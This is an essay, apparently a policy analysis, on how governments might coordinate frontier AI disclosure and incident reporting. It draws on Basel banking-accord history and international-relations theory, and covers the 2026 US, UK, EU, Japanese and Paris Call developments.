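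Suppose, to use invented figures, that legislators reject any capital requirement below 6 per cent, because banks might fail, or above 7 per cent, because domestic banks would lose business abroad. The regulator can choose any figure in between. After a banking crisis, legislators insist on at least 8 per cent, and any choice now angers somebody. But if the regulator persuades foreign regulators to adopt 8 per cent too, domestic banks lose less business under a strict rule, and their supporters might tolerate 9. The regulator could then choose any figure from 8 to 9 per cent.

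According to Simmons, American officials tightened bank capital rules after savings and loan institutions failed, but worried that strict rules would handicap American banks. Their agreement with Britain led to the Basel accord of 1988. In a later book, *Regulating capital*, Singer compares banking with securities and insurance, where regulators diverged, and links the divergence in insurance to fragmented regulation at home. Individual states supervise insurers in the United States, so no single American regulator feels the full pressure.

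The theory explains why a regulator asks for a common rule. Whether other countries agree depends on their own regulators, who may see no need for one.

### Drezner: agreement among the largest markets

Drezner, in *All Politics Is Global*, attributes power over international rules to the size of a government's domestic market, and by this measure he counts two great powers, the United States and the European Union. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2007), he calls agreement between the great powers "a necessary and sufficient condition" for effective global governance of an issue. They agree when the benefits of coordination exceed the adjustment costs, meaning the burden of changing rules that firms and voters have already adapted to. People who can't easily move to another line of work, such as farmers, fight hardest against such changes.

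Genetically modified crops are his clearest case of failure. Americans and Europeans started with different rules, each side had farmers, companies or consumers who would lose from a change, and neither market was large enough to force the other to give way. Other countries split between the two systems. His case on medicines suggests that great powers can work around agreements that campaigners win against their wishes. In 2001 groups such as Oxfam helped secure a declaration that loosened patent rules to protect public health. The United States then signed bilateral trade deals with stricter patent terms than the ones the campaigners had opposed.

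Ann Florini, replying to Drezner in Cato Unbound (2007), thought his book valuable but narrower than he claimed. She reads it as an argument that everything depends on adjustment costs, and proposes climate change as a test. But nobody can measure these costs accurately in advance, and if we infer them from a government's refusal, the theory cannot be proved wrong. David Bach and Abraham Newman make a different criticism in *Even Giants*. They compare securities regulation with data protection and argue that regulatory capacity matters alongside market size, so a government with a huge market but no competent regulator may have little influence.

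### An invented bargain

A disclosure rule can benefit two countries overall and still fail because one of them would lose from it. In a simple example, home state A has the developers and host state B has only customers. A rule that made developers disclose what they know about their models' dangers would make A's public safer by an amount worth 4 and B's public safer by an amount worth 12, but A would lose secrets and staff time worth 10. A refuses because it would be worse off by 6 (4 − 10 = −6), even though the two countries together would gain 6 (4 + 12 − 10 = 6).

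Suppose access to B's market is worth 7 to A, and B makes access conditional on disclosure. A must choose between disclosing, at −6, and losing the market, at −7, so it discloses. B gains 12, while A is worse off than before B set the condition. Simmons thought much financial harmonisation worked this way. She wrote that most of it in the 1980s and 1990s was not "cooperative", because the dominant centres had changed everyone else's choices.

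B could also buy A's consent. Any payment between 6 and 12 would leave both better off, and a payment of 9 would give each a net gain of 3. Governments seldom give each other cash in exchange for regulation, but they can offer something else of value, such as test results.

The threat works only if market access is worth more than 6 to A. A country whose market is worth 2 can't make it work alone. Three such countries together would leave A indifferent, so at least four are needed. But if developers must publish the information, each of the four will benefit whether or not it joined in the threat, so each has a reason to let the others take the risk.

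The model omits several things that decide real cases:

- **B's own losses.** If B shuts the model out, its hospitals and companies lose a useful product. Once A has refused, carrying out the threat gains B little except less exposure to the model and a reputation for meaning what it says. A may guess that B will back down.
- **Politics inside A.** The cost of 10 falls on a few companies that can afford lobbyists. The benefit of 4 is spread over millions of people who may never hear of the rule.
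- **Ignorance.** B can't know that disclosure is worth 12 until it has read what the developers disclose.
- **Retaliation.** A might answer with tariffs, or withhold something else that B needs.

It also treats disclosure as all or nothing. Suppose a confidential report to B's regulator would do A only 3 units of harm, because rival companies never see it, and would still bring A 4 units of benefit. A would agree without any threat. Negotiators can often do more by making disclosure less harmful than by looking for a bigger threat.

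### Whose interests differ in frontier AI

In a 2026 commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin cite the Stanford AI Index, which counted 59 notable models from American developers in the previous year and one from British developers. American companies would therefore bear most of the cost of a disclosure rule, while people everywhere would share the benefit.

Simmons's framework needs adjusting for frontier AI. She assumed that the dominant centre writes the rule and others react. The United States has the developers, but the EU and a few American states moved first, and the US federal government is among those deciding whether to follow. Other countries' refusal to follow also matters less. If Canada declines to copy California's law, Californians are no worse off, and Canadians can still read the published reports. A country that offered developers a refuge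 from reporting would do much more harm, and would belong in the same category as bank-secrecy jurisdictions. Regulators may start sharing confidential incident reports, as they did trading information after Barings, if governments come to believe that a fault in one country will soon appear in others.

A home state may also want to keep some information to itself, at least for a while. Suppose a new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software. The first government to test it can repair its own systems before anyone else knows of the danger, so even a government that intends to tell its allies has a reason to wait a few weeks. The delay can put other countries at risk, because attackers can study a published repair to work out which flaw it fixes, then use the flaw against countries that haven't yet made the repair.

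Agencies within one government disagree about this too. A cyber defence agency will usually want silence until the repair is ready, while a consumer regulator will want to warn customers sooner. A foreign official who negotiates with only one of them may get a promise that the other can block. Lee and Hedlin describe oversight in China as divided among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the main economic planning agency and others. Some of these agencies lack technical skill, and many of the best experts work in research institutes that have no power to demand access to a company's models.

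Testing budgets are also unequal. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main US testing body, a centre in the Commerce Department, at $15 million, and that of Britain's AI Security Institute at nearly $90 million. The Greek news site Reporter gives the British figure as about £66 million a year, out of £240 million that the government allocated in 2025. By Lee and Hedlin's figures, Britain spends about six times as much on its institute as the United States does on its centre, although it produces almost none of the models. The comparison probably understates American capacity because it excludes the security agencies' spending on their own testing. Even so, Britain has testing capacity to offer other countries in negotiations. A country with neither developers nor testers is in a weaker position, because it would struggle to check a disclosure even if it received one.

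Some observers think these divisions matter less than they appear to. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, a July 2026 commentary republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds that the major powers worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape control. It also finds them converging on similar compute thresholds, such as the roughly 10²⁶ operations that South Korea's decree uses as a reference point. This is useful evidence that negotiators could agree on which subjects disclosures should cover, but it does little to settle who should learn of a danger first. A shared fear of cyberattacks can also make governments more secretive about a model that is good at them.

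### Washington's voluntary accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The signatories promise to find and fix safety problems, but Lee and Hedlin point out that the accord does not require them to notify regulators and sets no deadlines for reporting.

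The administration's stated reason is that it does not want to hold the industry back. Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. His June 2026 executive order rejected mandatory licensing and directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before release.

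The interest-based explanation starts from the country's position as the main home state. In the invented bargain's terms, the accord looks like an attempt to get the domestic benefit of 4 without bearing the full cost of 10. Companies check their own models more carefully, and foreign governments receive nothing they could use. Drezner would expect this from a great power whose companies face high adjustment costs. The two explanations are hard to separate, though, because a president who sincerely believed that regulation slows innovation would have signed the same document.

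No federal regulator has had to answer to Congress for frontier AI the way bank supervisors answer for banks, and Lee and Hedlin note that bills to require reporting have stalled. So no agency has faced competing demands for safety and competitiveness. The security incidents of summer 2026 increased the pressure for safety, and in October the White House task force said that developers must report such incidents. Trump's resistance to binding requirements "appears to be shifting", according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (Reuters, published by bdnews24, 2026). If Singer is right, American officials should now begin to want similar duties for foreign developers. The incident channel with China may be an early sign of this, but it could equally come from a fear of accidents.

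### British access to American models

Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal right to see a model before release, so it depends on agreements with developers. In September 2026, Anthropic did not give the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying that only certain American organisations could use it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Later that month, it emerged that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

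This was a request from the Office of the National Cyber Director about the order of testing, although headlines called it a block or a ban. A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and also gave a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". Earlier in the year, the government had gone further and stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

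The official reason for the request is nearly the same as the self-interested one. A state that repairs its own systems first is relatively safe for a while, and during that time it also keeps any offensive use of the model to itself. No public evidence shows that this second advantage influenced the request, but a British official could not have ruled it out and might reasonably have planned for it.

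The British government said that AI's risks cross borders and that no country can handle them alone. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants Britain to be an "honest broker" that helps to write one set of global principles, and plans to make this the main focus of its G20 presidency in 2027. Britain would also have self-interested reasons to want this, because it has many AI users and hardly any frontier developers. Common disclosure rules would cost its companies little, and writing them would give its institute a central role.

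*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that Washington had dropped the request. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute would have access before release. The Telegraph credited his lobbying. Narayan credited a summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

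The reversal fits poorly with Drezner's argument, since a country outside his two great powers changed American policy in about two weeks. He could answer that the decision was always Washington's and that Washington could change it again. Narayan seemed to accept this when he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Bach and Newman's emphasis on capacity explains the reversal better. Britain made no public threat to close its market, but it has a large team of testers whose findings help protect American systems too. If those findings were worth an extra 7 to A in the invented bargain, A's result from sharing would rise from −6 to 1, and A would share willingly.

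Simmons's account of information sharing also fits, because the arrangement is bilateral and gives nothing to Canada or Japan. Alternatively, American agencies may simply have finished reviewing the models they were worried about.

### The EU and Japan

The EU considers its AI Act sufficient. The Act is binding, it applies to foreign developers that sell in Europe, and the AI Office can enforce it, whereas the White House accord depends on goodwill.

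The EU's interests would also lead it to the same position. Most of the developers that have to file reports are foreign (France's Mistral is an exception), so Europeans receive much of the benefit of disclosure and bear less of the cost. European officials and companies have also spent years preparing to apply the Act, and reopening it for an international agreement would give its opponents a chance to weaken it. These are the adjustment costs Drezner describes, and they grow each year the Act is in force.

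The Act can get information to EU authorities, as it may have done when OpenAI notified them about the Hugging Face incident. But it doesn't require anyone to warn the Canadian or South Korean governments, so it isn't sufficient for alerting countries outside the EU.

Drezner's crops case suggests that the United States and the EU will settle into rival systems, but rivalry would be less damaging for disclosure. A country either admits a modified crop or keeps it out, whereas a developer can file separate reports in Brussels and Sacramento with some duplicated work. Serious conflict would arise if one government prohibited what another required. The American request about British testing came close to this, but the testing was voluntary, so the companies could comply with the request without breaking British law. A similar request about reports to the AI Office would force a developer to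 disobey one government or the other.

Japan has taken the most relaxed position, with Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi arguing that countries can share technical knowledge without having the same rules. When Emmanuel Macron gathered leaders and companies for the Paris Call on 9 November, she supported closer exchanges on assessing risk and mentioned the expertise of Japan's AI safety institute. She also stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to a summary of her remarks by Libnanews (2026).

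A host state with a capable institute has good reasons to argue this way. Japan can learn from American and British testers without changing its domestic rules or taking sides between Washington and Brussels. The Paris text made this easy because the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Japan's position fits all three theories, so it does little to show which of them is right. It is still useful to negotiators, because Takaichi's reservation was about how governments monitor models, and a country can keep its own method of monitoring while using the same incident form as everyone else.

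## Agree through a network of regulators

The agencies that will receive AI incident reports can write a common form themselves, without a treaty. Japan could then use the same form as other countries while monitoring models in its own way. Bank supervisors have worked like this since the 1970s in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for how much capital banks should hold. Most of the world copied the Committee's first standard. The second relied on banks' own risk models and was only just coming into use when the 2008 financial crisis began. At the start of 2026, the United States still had not adopted the last part of the third.

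### How a network makes a rule

Specialists from the member agencies meet, usually several times a year, and draft a text. They revise it until nobody objects, because the network has no power to bind a member that is outvoted. They publish the draft, collect comments from companies and the public, and revise it again. The Basel Committee, for example, published three drafts of its second standard between 1999 and 2003. The final text has no legal force, so each agency puts it into effect at home under whatever powers its legislature has given it.

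A supervisor may agree to a standard in good faith and then fail to deliver it at home. An American bank regulator can write capital rules itself, but it must first publish a proposal and respond to comments, which gives banks that lost the argument in Basel another chance to make it. In the EU, the European Parliament and the national governments can amend the rules before they become law.

AI agencies have much less freedom than bank supervisors to carry out what they agree on. California's legislators wrote the definition of a critical safety incident into SB 53, and EU lawmakers wrote theirs into the AI Act, so even if officials in Sacramento and Brussels agreed on a single definition, neither office could adopt it alone. They could still usefully agree on the order of questions on their forms, a list of contacts, and how to read some ambiguous phrases.

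### Slaughter and Verdier

Anne-Marie Slaughter, an international lawyer, made the best-known case for networks in *A New World Order* (2004). She argued that states increasingly deal with each other through direct contact between officials who do the same job, such as judges or bank supervisors. These officials can agree faster than diplomats because they know the subject and don't need a parliament to ratify every change. They also keep meeting for years, so an official who breaks a promise loses the trust of people whose help she will need later.

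Slaughter had in mind activities such as exchanging information, helping with each other's investigations and harmonising rules. Trust probably helps most with exchanging information, where each side soon notices if the other stops reciprocating. Harmonising rules is harder because an agency has to impose costs on companies at home.

In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), Pierre-Hugues Verdier examined networks in banking, securities and competition law. He argued that regulators who meet abroad are constrained by the legislators and industries they answer to at home. These constraints hardly matter when every member gains from a common rule and they only have to choose one. They do matter in a distributive conflict, where each possible rule would burden different countries. They also matter after an agreement if a member would gain by cheating, since a network has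 no court and few sanctions.

AI regulators would face both sorts of problem. Choosing a date format for an incident form is easy, since nobody loses much. Choosing a compute threshold is a distributive conflict. If the American states lowered their threshold to the EU's, their laws would cover many more models, and the developers would complain to American legislators. If the EU raised its threshold to the American figure, it would stop covering most of the models it covers now. Even if everyone settled on the lower figure, a government could save its own companies money by quietly no longer asking for reports on the smaller models, and foreign officials might not notice for years.

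### The 1988 accord

On 26 June 1974 the German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on currency trades. Other banks had already paid it German marks that day but didn't receive the dollars they were due in New York. Later that year the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set up the Basel Committee. Its first agreement, in 1975, divided responsibility for supervising banks' foreign offices. Every member wanted somebody to be in charge of each office, so Verdier would expect a network to solve this sort of problem.

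Capital was harder to agree on. Esho, Farag and Reynolds (2025), three members of the Committee's secretariat, explain capital in *Bank regulation and supervision* as funding that bears losses before a bank's depositors do. The simplest form is common equity, which is what the bank owns minus what it owes. A bank with assets of $100 million and debts of $92 million has equity of $8 million. If $5 million of its loans go bad, the shareholders lose $5 million and the depositors lose nothing. If $10 million go bad, the bank owes more than it owns, and depositors who suspect this will rush to withdraw before the money runs out. Esho and colleagues count more than 150 systemic banking crises since 1970, and cite an estimate that the median crisis in a high-income country cost about 35 per cent of GDP in lost output over three years.

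Supervisors in different countries disagreed about what should count as capital. Common equity absorbs losses immediately and automatically. Subordinated debt, whose holders are repaid only after depositors, normally absorbs losses only once a bank has failed. A country that counts more of this debt as capital therefore has a weaker rule than one that accepts less, even if both require the same capital ratio.

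American officials' reasons for wanting a common rule fit Singer's account of pressure at home. Large American banks had lent heavily to several Latin American governments that stopped paying their debts in 1982. In 1983 Congress told regulators to enforce minimum capital levels and told officials to encourage other countries to strengthen their banks too. Talks in the Committee made slow progress, and in January 1987 the American agencies and the Bank of England published a joint proposal without the other members. They supervised New York and London, where every large international bank needed to do business, so foreign bankers had good reason to fear that the new rules would soon apply to them. The whole Committee issued a draft that December and a final accord in July 1988.

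The accord set a minimum of 8 per cent, but of assets weighted by risk. Suppose a bank holds $100 million each of US government bonds, home mortgages and loans to companies. The weights are 0, 50 and 100 per cent:

- government bonds: $100 million × 0 = $0
- mortgages: $100 million × 0.5 = $50 million
- company loans: $100 million × 1 = $100 million

The weighted total was $150 million, so the bank needed $12 million of capital. At least half of that had to be core capital, mainly common equity.

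Japanese banks owned large blocks of shares worth far more than the price recorded in their accounts. In an important concession, the accord let them count 45 per cent of these hidden gains as the weaker kind of capital.

Scholars still disagree about whom the accord served. In *Resolving the Regulator's Dilemma* (1989), Ethan Kapstein argued that supervisors had come to agree on the danger but needed American and British leadership to act on it. On his account, every country gained from safer banks. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors replied in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that American politicians had to satisfy both voters angry about reckless lending and bankers who feared foreign competition. In their view, a common rule let the politicians regulate at home and push part of the cost onto foreign banks, above all Japanese ones, which had been winning business while holding little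 capital.

John Wagster found in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996) that shareholders of Japanese banks gained as the terms emerged, by almost a third in total over the events he studied. If investors had agreed with Oatley and Nabors, the shares should have fallen. The concession on hidden gains may explain some of the rise. It also made Japanese banks depend on the Tokyo stock market, which lost nearly 40 per cent of its value in 1990, and they then struggled to meet the standard. American politicians may well have intended to shift costs to Japan, but the share prices suggest that they didn't achieve it in 1988, and no negotiator planned the crash that later hurt the Japanese banks.

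The joint proposal complicates Slaughter's argument. The Committee's members had expertise and had known each other for years, but the Committee still needed two members with large markets to make it move faster.

### Other countries copy it, and the crisis follows

The Committee wrote the accord for international banks in its dozen or so member countries. By 1994 nearly every country in the survey that Simmons cites reported a similar method. Commercial pressure accounted for much of this spread. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank added to that pressure from 1999, when they began assessing countries' financial systems partly against the Committee's principles for good supervision. Most governments were not represented on the Committee when it made the rules. It admitted China, India, Brazil and others only in 2009 and now has members from 28 jurisdictions.

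Under the crude 1988 weights, a bank needed $8 million of capital for a $100 million company loan whether the borrower was sound or nearly bankrupt. The Committee's second standard, Basel II (2004), let large banks estimate the risk themselves with their supervisor's approval. In one version, a bank estimated the probability that a borrower would default within a year and put it into a formula for the capital requirement. With the Committee's standard assumptions (a loss of 45 per cent if the borrower defaults, and a loan with two and a half years to run), a default probability of 1 per cent gave a requirement of about $7.4 million, and 0.5 per cent gave about $5.6 million. A bank that cut its estimate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent could free about $1.8 million for other uses.

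Supervisors had to judge whether a bank's estimate was honest, and the bank knew far more about its borrowers than they did. In June 2007 British regulators allowed Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, to use its own models. Northern Rock announced a 30 per cent increase in its interim dividend, and by September its depositors were queuing in the street to withdraw their savings.

Basel II doesn't deserve all the blame for the crisis. American banks had not switched to it when the crisis began, and many European banks had only just done so. Under the 1988 rules, banks had already learned to move loans into separate companies that needed very little capital. But the crisis discredited the idea that supervisors could safely let firms measure their own risk. The Committee later asked large banks to assess the same hypothetical borrowers, and reported in 2013 that differences between their methods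 could move a bank with a 10 per cent capital ratio down to 8 per cent or up to 12. Regulators who compare two developers' risk assessments under SB 53 will have the same trouble.

### Basel III and the slow adopters

The Committee published Basel III in December 2010, a little over two years after Lehman Brothers failed. A treaty would probably have taken longer to write, and much longer to ratify. The new standard required common equity of 4.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets plus a buffer of 2.5 per cent, and it added a simpler ratio that doesn't depend on the banks' models. In 2017 the Committee finished the package with a limit on how far banks can lower their capital requirements by using their own models. Roughly, if the standard method requires $100 million of capital, a bank's own model can't bring the figure below $72.5 million.

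Since 2012 the Committee has also sent teams to compare members' national rules with the standard, and it publishes their grades: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. In December 2014 it rated the United States largely compliant and the EU materially non-compliant, partly because the EU exempted many of the derivatives that banks sell to industrial companies. European lawmakers kept the exemption. Investors and other supervisors could see exactly where the EU had departed from the standard, which would have been harder under a vaguer agreement, but the Committee could not penalize the EU.

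The United States then held up the 2017 package. In July 2023 its bank regulators proposed rules that they expected to raise requirements for large banks by about 16 per cent. Banks lobbied hard and ran television advertisements against the plan, and a year later the Federal Reserve's head of supervision offered to cut the increase to about 9 per cent for the largest banks. The agencies finalised neither version, and at the start of 2026 the officials President Trump had since put in charge were preparing a lighter replacement. In the meantime, large American banks remained under the earlier parts of Basel III, which the agencies had adopted in 2013.

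Other members reacted as Verdier's theory would predict. The EU began to apply most of the package in January 2025 but postponed the part on trading risk, citing the American delay. Britain put off its version until January 2027 for a similar reason. Each wanted to protect its banks from competitors subject to looser rules.

Slaughter's theory explains how a small group of officials could draft detailed standards and rewrite them after a disaster, but it is less helpful for judging whether governments will keep applying a standard once their banks object. For AI, this suggests giving a network of regulators the technical work first and expecting trouble with any requirement that raises costs for one country's developers.

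### Failing together

Roberta Romano of Yale Law School argued in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014) that the Basel standards can do harm even when everyone obeys them, because regulators can't know in advance which rules are right and a worldwide rule spreads any mistake worldwide. The low risk weights for mortgages and highly rated securities gave banks in many countries the same reason to buy the same assets, so they lost money together. With more varied rules, some banks would have held other assets. Romano proposed letting countries depart from the standard if other members first reviewed the departure for danger to the wider system and then kept monitoring it.

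Defenders of common standards reply that banks lend to each other across borders, so one country's failed experiment can cause banks in neighbouring countries to fail. They add that without common standards, governments would be tempted to loosen their rules to attract business, and that the Basel figures are minimums, which a cautious country can exceed. This last point is weaker than it seems, because a country can raise its overall requirement and still leave mortgages looking safer than company loans, so its banks will go on buying mortgages.

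A disclosure rule affects behaviour much less than a capital rule does. Two developers can fill in the same form while running their safety work quite differently, and the form makes the difference easier to see. Romano's objection is much stronger against a common test. If every government accepts a single test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, and the test misses one route, every developer may miss it too. Some will also train their models to do well on that test. Governments could avoid much of this by letting each institute design its own tests but having them all report results in one format.

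### The network of AI institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits "safety" but fairly describes what the members do together.

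Their main joint work is testing. In the first exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 model and learned that small differences in method could change the results. In 2025 members tested models in ten languages, and then tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. The Basel Committee ran a similar exercise with hypothetical borrowers, but only some 25 years after bank supervisors had agreed on a rule. It seems better to run these exercises before agreeing on a rule, as the institutes are doing.

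Countries may never get a shared disclosure rule through a network of regulators, since the network can't issue rules and few of its members could apply them. The European Commission is the clear exception, because its AI Office can demand documents from developers and ask for fines. If the network agreed on a format for evaluation results, the AI Office could write it into guidance for companies, while the other institutes could only ask developers to use it.

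### The September statement

The leaders of Finland and Norway and their co-signatories call on companies to develop "transparent safety protocols" in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). These protocols would include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks. The signatories also want governments to coordinate standards and share incident reports, and UN member states to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The Hindustan Times points out that nobody has specified those thresholds.

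This is weak as a disclosure agreement. The leaders call for testing and shared reports but don't promise laws requiring either, and no company signed. They also don't define a serious incident or say who should receive the reports.

The signatories represent 20 countries, though press counts vary. The list has 22 names, but two are Finland's president and prime minister, and one is Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) gives the same total. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* also agrees, counting Singapore, the EU and 19 others. Singapore is not the only Asian country involved, since the foreign ministers of Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates and the president of Kazakhstan also signed.

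Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wanted European and American authorities to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison. He is right that enforcement doesn't have to wait for diplomacy, but shared incident reports might get a warning to Nairobi or Singapore, which a European prosecution wouldn't do.

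### What the Paris Call asks for

The Paris Call of 9 November goes further because companies signed it along with governments. Its full text on Government.nl covers most of what a disclosure network would need, in wording that ranges from firm to very tentative.

| Subject | Undertaking | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Information about models | Developers "commit to disclose" capabilities, limitations and known risks | When, to whom and in how much detail |
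| Test results | Signatories agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository | Who decides what is sensitive; who runs the repository |
| Independent evaluation | Developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Who decides what is appropriate |
| Incidents | Signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents alike and sharing timely information | Definition, deadline and recipient |
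| Whistleblowers | Governments commit to offer secure, confidential channels | Which agency receives the complaint |

The promise to publish test results is the most useful item for comparing models. Global News thought that a standard format could clarify companies' cryptic warnings about their own products. The promise is also fairly easy to check by seeing whether a public repository exists by the end of 2027.

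The passage on incidents is much weaker. Governments and companies agree to recognise the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A signatory could meet this commitment by holding one meeting and concluding that no mechanism would help. However, the passage covers a better range of events than the American state laws do, because it includes "material precursor signals of serious harm", and so covers some warnings that come before anyone is hurt.

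The published versions also differ on verification. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy, participants agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves out verification. Canada may have posted an earlier draft. Still, a Canadian official asked to help verify a developer's claims could point out that the text her government published does not call verification urgent.

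### Who signed in Paris

The Prime Minister of Canada lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The list also includes ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and four research and civil-society groups. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* report the same states and companies. The Dutch list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, making nine states, but omits Sakana AI of Tokyo, leaving nine companies.

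Three governments may have joined after Canada posted its list, which Ottawa said it was still updating. Global News also counted Japan among the first endorsers. But Dutch officials could have mistaken the attendance list for the list of signatories. According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, French officials named eight foreign governments whose leaders took part in the meeting. The nine states on the Dutch list are those eight and France. In the summary of national statements in Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), Finland's president confirms his support for the declaration, while the British and Japanese leaders only take part in the discussion.

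Six signatures are certain. The other three are likely, because a government that signed the declaration lists them on its website, but anyone relying on Britain's or Japan's signature should confirm it with that country's government. ABC Color mentions seven companies because executives from seven attended, and others signed without attending. There is no public explanation for Sakana AI.

Stanciuc reports that Scott Bessent took part for the United States without signing. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway appear on both the September and Paris lists. Germany, Spain, Singapore, Australia and the European Commission endorsed the September statement but are missing from the Paris lists. The Commission was the only September signatory with its own frontier AI regulator. Both texts remain open, so some of those missing may still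 join.

### Signs that a network is failing

The easiest sign to spot is language so vague that two honest people could disagree about whether a member had complied. The Basel Committee's reviewers could mark down the EU because the standard contained numbers and definitions. A reviewer of the Paris Call would have little to measure, and Stanciuc notes that the signatories set no shared risk limits. A network can survive a vague first text if the next one is more exact. If the Paris signatories meet again in 2027 and still only recognise the value of a common incident classification, outsiders should conclude that the signatories disagree about it or have lost interest.

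Members also need legal powers, or a close connection to an agency that has them. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents of the Paris text, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Canada's prime minister signed both statements, and its AI institute belongs to the testing network, but no Canadian law requires a frontier developer to report an incident to the institute or the network. Canada could create that requirement with a short statute, but not through another meeting.

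The most serious problem is that the United States, the main home of frontier developers, has not joined either political text on what developers should disclose. It does belong to the AI institutes' network, where members compare tests. Without the American agencies, the 1987 proposal would have been a British rule that did not apply to banks in New York. The companies' signatures partly make up for the American absence, since OpenAI and Anthropic can publish a model's known risks without waiting for Congress. But the White House's request about British testing suggests that they may not be able to do so against their own government's wishes.

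## Decide whether a treaty is needed

Officials in a regulator network can agree on an incident form, but they can't oblige their governments to keep using it, as a treaty can. But treaties take years to come into force and usually lose provisions in the process, so whether to pursue one depends on which disclosure task governments want to make permanent.

### What a treaty adds to a network

A state that joins a treaty is bound to the other parties under international law, and they can demand that it comply long after the officials who negotiated the treaty have left office. Developers are bound by domestic law, so the treaty adds a commitment by each state to pass the necessary law and keep it in force.

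This commitment matters most for sharing secrets. California's statute names no foreign recipient for incident reports, and state officials can't get round this by signing a memorandum with British officials, because an agreement between agencies doesn't override a statute. Congress could authorise the exchange without a treaty, but it would have little reason to unless foreign legislatures did the same, and a treaty lets them all commit together.

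A treaty can also oblige every party to fund a permanent secretariat that keeps the contact list current and answers the phone at night, whereas a network usually relies on officials lent by its members, who have other jobs. A treaty can also set up a panel to hear disputes, such as when one state suspects another of withholding a warning. But governments rarely accept binding rulings on anything close to national security, so the panel is probably only a small advantage for AI incidents.

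Treaties give some protection against a change of government or a change of mind. When the White House asked developers to withhold new models from British testers, and when it later dropped the request, nobody broke a legal duty, because none existed. But most treaties let their members leave. Under the exit clause in the Council of Europe's AI convention, if a president took office on 20 January 2029 and gave notice that day, the country would be out by 1 May. The laws a country passed to comply would stay in force until its legislature repealed them, so they may protect better than the treaty itself.

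### What it costs

A state that signs a treaty normally has to ratify it before being bound to carry it out, and ratification often requires a vote in parliament. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present have to approve the treaty. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement instead, but the next president can usually abandon it as easily.

Negotiators also weaken a treaty's text to attract members. Suppose six states want developers to report incidents within 72 hours and four will accept only "without undue delay". A treaty for all ten will contain the vaguer phrase. The six can keep the deadline in a treaty of their own, but it will not cover most developers if the United States is one of the other four. Negotiators can avoid this choice by allowing reservations, which let a state exempt itself from part of a treaty when it joins, but reservations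 make it harder to know what each member has promised.

Amending a treaty can be harder than writing it. If all 21 parties to a treaty must accept any amendment, and each has a 95 per cent chance of doing so within two years, the chance that all of them accept in time is 0.95²¹, or about 34 per cent. This figure is only illustrative because it assumes that governments decide independently, when in fact they influence each other, but it shows how a few slow parliaments could delay a change that almost everyone supports.

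### Why finance mostly did without treaties

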